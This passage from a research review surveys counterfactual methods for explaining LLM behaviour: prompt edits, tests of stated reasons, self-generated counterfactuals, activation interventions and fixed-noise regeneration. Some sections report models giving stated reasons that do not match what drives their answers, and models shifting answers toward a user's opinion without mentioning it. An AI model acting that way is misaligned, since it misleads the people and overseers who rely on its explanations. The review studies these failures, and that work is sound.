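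Goethals and colleagues solve this by running the model many times and scoring the texts with a separate classifier. The average score can then cross a threshold, much as an input crosses a decision boundary. In one example, GPT-2, an early LLM, wrote 100 texts in response to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most were negative, but their sentiment varied widely. Without the word "horrible" in the prompt, the average sentiment became positive although many texts were still negative, so the word explains the average but not the sentiment of any single text.

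Their search replaces each word of the prompt with underscores, one word at a time, then generates new texts and scores them. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first. For headlines that led LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B to write right-leaning news stories, the average explanation was barely longer than one word.

Some of these explanations may be due to chance, because the search generated only ten stories per trial. Suppose a model writes a right-leaning story 60% of the time, the threshold is 50%, and covering a certain word has no effect. Ten new stories will still include fewer than five right-leaning ones about 17% of the time. In a 20-word headline, about three irrelevant words would be counted as explanations. Underscores also make a prompt unnatural, so the output may change because of them rather than the missing word.

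### Editing the prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a second LLM to write the edits, which keeps them fluent. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

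In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first value, rounds down, and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. It reappeared with "upper" and "lower" but not with "multiplier" and "offset". The code did the same thing whatever the parameters were called, so the misleading names caused the error.

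This is a counterfactual explanation in the original sense, except that a rate changes instead of a single prediction. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the investigator's written summary may be partly wrong, so they rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

They used those effects to test whether tools that read an LLM's internal values help predict its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour, with and without each of three tools that describe the internal values in words or as lists of features. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. In an analysis of one tool, the descriptions explicitly stated the link for only 0.6% of the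 edits that changed the behaviour.

### Do a model's stated reasons match its behaviour?

An LLM can also give reasons for its answer, and edits to the prompt can test them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions based on tables of data, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A second model then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, in which at most two features differed. It predicted once without seeing the stated reasons and once after seeing them. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons delivered:

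(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for example, the score is 0.08/0.30, or 27%. The reasons helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11% to 37%. But roughly 6% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the new answer wrong.

GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations when deciding whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A preference for sparing women can explain both answers, but the principle can't.

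However, each model answered each question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests of this kind because an LLM's answers and explanations can vary between runs. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, so chance is a less likely explanation, but 30 responses to each version would have settled whether the result was due to chance.

It is also unclear whether an LLM has special access to its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more helpful than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which they attribute to self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour just as well as its own. The two studies used different tasks, and the second tested only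 small models, so both results could be right.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A doctor who gets a prediction of heart disease from an LLM could ask it what would have to be different for the prediction to change. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested answers to such questions by giving the altered input back to the model, and found that their reliability varied with the model and the dataset. But this test measures only validity, so an LLM can pass it by changing far more of the input than necessary.

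Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured the excess. They built three small tables with every possible combination of a few features. The house-price table, for example, had 1,600 houses that differed in floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each model first predicted whether each house cost more than $1.5 million. These predictions revealed the model's whole decision boundary, so Mayne and colleagues could look up the nearest valid counterfactual for every house. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and tested it in a new conversation, so the earlier exchange could not influence the answer.

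The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When the request didn't mention the size of the change, the counterfactuals were usually valid but changed the input much more than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid on all three tables, but on house prices they overshot the nearest valid one by 42% of the largest distance in the table. When o3 had to make a house expensive, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the table, with the most rooms and floors, which tells a reader almost nothing about where the boundary is.

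When the models were asked for the smallest possible change, most of their counterfactuals were invalid. Average validity on the income table fell from 97% to 36%. The valid ones were very close to the nearest possible counterfactual, partly because small changes work mainly for inputs already near the boundary. No model found the nearest counterfactual for more than 32% of the inputs in any table.

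Mayne and colleagues ruled out an unstable decision boundary as the cause, because 91% of the failed counterfactuals they checked for Llama 3.3 70B also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also ruled out difficulty calculating distances, because o3 always picked the closest of four houses in a separate test. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B suggests another cause. In 30 examples, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered input, and it often referred to the classifier as if it were some other model. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

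A program could avoid the problem by trying altered inputs on the model until one changed its output, which is per-query optimisation again. The doctor would then get a tested counterfactual instead of the model's guess.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated the validity test on ordinary text, using film reviews and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. Across ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, each doubling in size raised validity by about 12 percentage points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. Asking a model to identify the important words first made its edits smaller and closer to people's choices. The resulting explanations can look more sensible, but they are less accurate because the edits are less likely to change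 the model's prediction.

This improvement with size doesn't contradict the earlier results. Nobody can list every possible film review, so Kalyvas and colleagues could not measure how far each edit was from the nearest one that worked. Both studies used models that are now old, so the failure rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Changing the model's internal values

Researchers who have a model's weights can change its activations, the numbers that its layers compute and pass on, and compare the outputs. Causal abstraction uses such changes to test whether a simple description of the computation is correct. Stanford AI Lab researchers explain it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum in a particular unit, and then adds the third.

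For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the intermediate sum should be 1 + 3 = 4 and the output 4 + 5 = 9. For 4, 5 and 6, they should be 9 and 15. To test whether a unit stores the intermediate sum, researchers run the network on the second set of numbers and record the unit's activation. They then run the network on the first set, replacing the unit's activation with the recorded one. If the unit does store the sum, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. This replacement is called an interchange intervention, and the share of input pairs for which the network gives the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

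An average accuracy can hide a consistent pattern of failure. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small GPT-2 model to compute "(A and B) or C". The hypothesis that one set of activations in the seventh layer stored the final answer had an accuracy of about 78%, but it worked mainly for inputs where "A and B" was false. For those inputs the answer is C, so activations that stored only C would pass the test.

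High accuracy can also be misleading. Researchers often have to search for a mapping between the activations and the steps of their hypothesis, and a flexible enough mapping can make almost any hypothesis fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports accuracies above 80% for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The test is informative only if researchers restrict the mapping.

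### Rewriting a text with the same random noise

Suppose a researcher changes an LLM so that it places the Louvre in Rome, and wants to know how a text it wrote earlier would have turned out with that change. A new text from the changed model may differ from the old one just because sampling is random. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) keeps the randomness fixed, as Pearl's definition of a counterfactual requires.

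An LLM computes a score for each possible next token. The Gumbel-max trick adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the token with the largest (score + noise)

If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, this method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. All the randomness is now in the noise, so the LLM becomes a structural causal model.

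Suppose the scores are 2 for "Paris" and 0 for "Rome", and the noise added to them is 0.3 and 1.1. The model picks "Paris" because its total is higher, 2.3 to 1.1. If the change to the model makes the scores 0.5 and 1, the same noise gives totals of 0.8 and 2.1, so the counterfactual text has "Rome". With noise of 1.5 and 0.2 instead, both texts would have had "Paris".

The noise behind an existing text is unknown, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it. At each position, they draw a total for the token that appeared and then lower totals for all the others. Subtracting the model's scores from these totals leaves noise that could have produced the text. This inference is Pearl's abduction step. Changing the model is the action step, and regenerating the text with the same noise is the prediction step.

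They applied this to GPT2-XL after an editing method called MEMIT had changed the model to place the Louvre in Rome. The edit should not have affected texts that began with the first few words of random Wikipedia sentences, but the counterfactuals typically differed from the originals by 10% to 15%. Other ways of changing a model had larger side effects. In sentences about the Louvre, the edit changed more than the city. In one, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

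Ravfogel and colleagues take this as evidence that the edit was not precise, or that GPT2-XL associates certain facts with certain cities. The change may also be a reasonable consequence of the edit, since a museum in Rome would probably have had a different founder. Measuring how much text changed doesn't distinguish side effects from such consequences. Every changed token also affects the scores of all later tokens, so a small initial difference can grow.

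In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues that fixing the noise is usually the wrong choice for explaining an LLM, because it favours texts similar to the original. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), which describes a parallel method, illustrates this bias with two tokens, A and B. If the model picked A when its probability was 60%, a new prompt that raises that probability to 70% will always produce A again.

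The effect also appears when the probability falls. If the new prompt lowers A to 50%, fixed noise still produces A in 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of cases. An auditor who wants to know how the new prompt affects the model needs the 50%, and can get it by running the model repeatedly. Beckers recommends this method, which works even for commercial models whose sampling outsiders can't control. Fixed noise is more appropriate when the aim is similarity. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses it to rewrite a student's work so that it would earn a different score but still resemble the original.

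As with image generators, matching probabilities don't guarantee matching counterfactuals, so replacing the Gumbel-max trick with another sampling procedure could change the result.

### How a suggestion changes a model's reasoning

Many recent LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out something that influenced them. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of a user's opinion. They gave two models posts about difficult ethical situations and asked whether the person who wrote each post was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user added that they thought the person was in the wrong. The researchers treated the judgement of an online community as the correct answer.

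To isolate the effect of the opinion, Im and colleagues keep the response fixed instead of the noise. They place the same finished response after both prompts and record the model's next-token probabilities at every position. Since the response is identical, any difference in the probabilities must come from the opinion. They measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

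They then trained a small network to adjust the activations halfway through the model so that the probabilities under one prompt would match those under the other. This removed 47.8% of the divergence for the DeepSeek model. A version trained to match the other prompt's activations instead removed only 20.4%, and it increased the divergence for Gemma. Bringing the activations closer to those under the other prompt evidently doesn't always bring the model's behaviour closer.

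The most influential adjustments were often at the question's words and at filler tokens, such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. To check this in the original models, Im and colleagues copied the real activations at those positions from one prompt to the other, without using the trained network. The last column of the table shows how much of the divergence this removed.

| Model | Accuracy without opinion | Accuracy with opinion | Responses found to mention the opinion | Divergence removed |
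|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 76.2% | 72.6% | 4 of 500 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.3% | 62.5% | 113 of 500 | 19.3% |

Copying activations at the same number of random places had a much smaller effect. The opinion therefore acts partly through tokens that look meaningless to a reader, though more than 80% of its effect remains unexplained. The drop in accuracy probably understates how often the answer changed, because the user's opinion was sometimes correct. The keyword search may also have missed some mentions. Both models are small, and the experiment covers only one kind of suggestion.

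These results don't contradict Karvonen and colleagues' tests, in which the reading tools failed. Those tests excluded tools that change activations, because changing activations is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess.

### Which ideas carry over from the four approaches?

Like the earlier methods, the prompt methods search for a small, plausible change, but they try edits one by one instead of following gradients, and they need many responses for each edit. They don't need a latent space, because an LLM can write fluent edits directly. Karvonen and colleagues' investigator also chooses which edits to try, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

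A generator trained for one classifier, like the Model-based Counterfactual Synthesizer, is less useful for explaining LLMs because a general-purpose LLM can write edits for any model. Amortised generation is still used to make changes inside the model. Im and colleagues trained a network that outputs these changes for any new prompt in a single pass.

The closest parallel to CounterNet's joint training is Karvonen and colleagues' attempt to teach models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B both improved considerably and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, including on prompts from a source not used in training. However, they learned only to judge proposed edits, not to generate them. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results, and confident explanations that were often wrong misled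 strong predictor models.

Interventions on separate mechanisms are the hardest idea to transfer to LLMs. Sauer and Geiger knew where to intervene because they had built their image model from separate parts. Nobody builds an ordinary LLM this way, and the Louvre edit shows how hard it is to change only one fact. The Stanford researchers describe a way to train a network to have such parts. In the addition example, they would copy the activation for 4 + 5 into the run on 1, 3 and 5, and train the network to output 14. But the developer has to know the correct steps in advance, which is easy for addition and unrealistic for an open-ended conversation.
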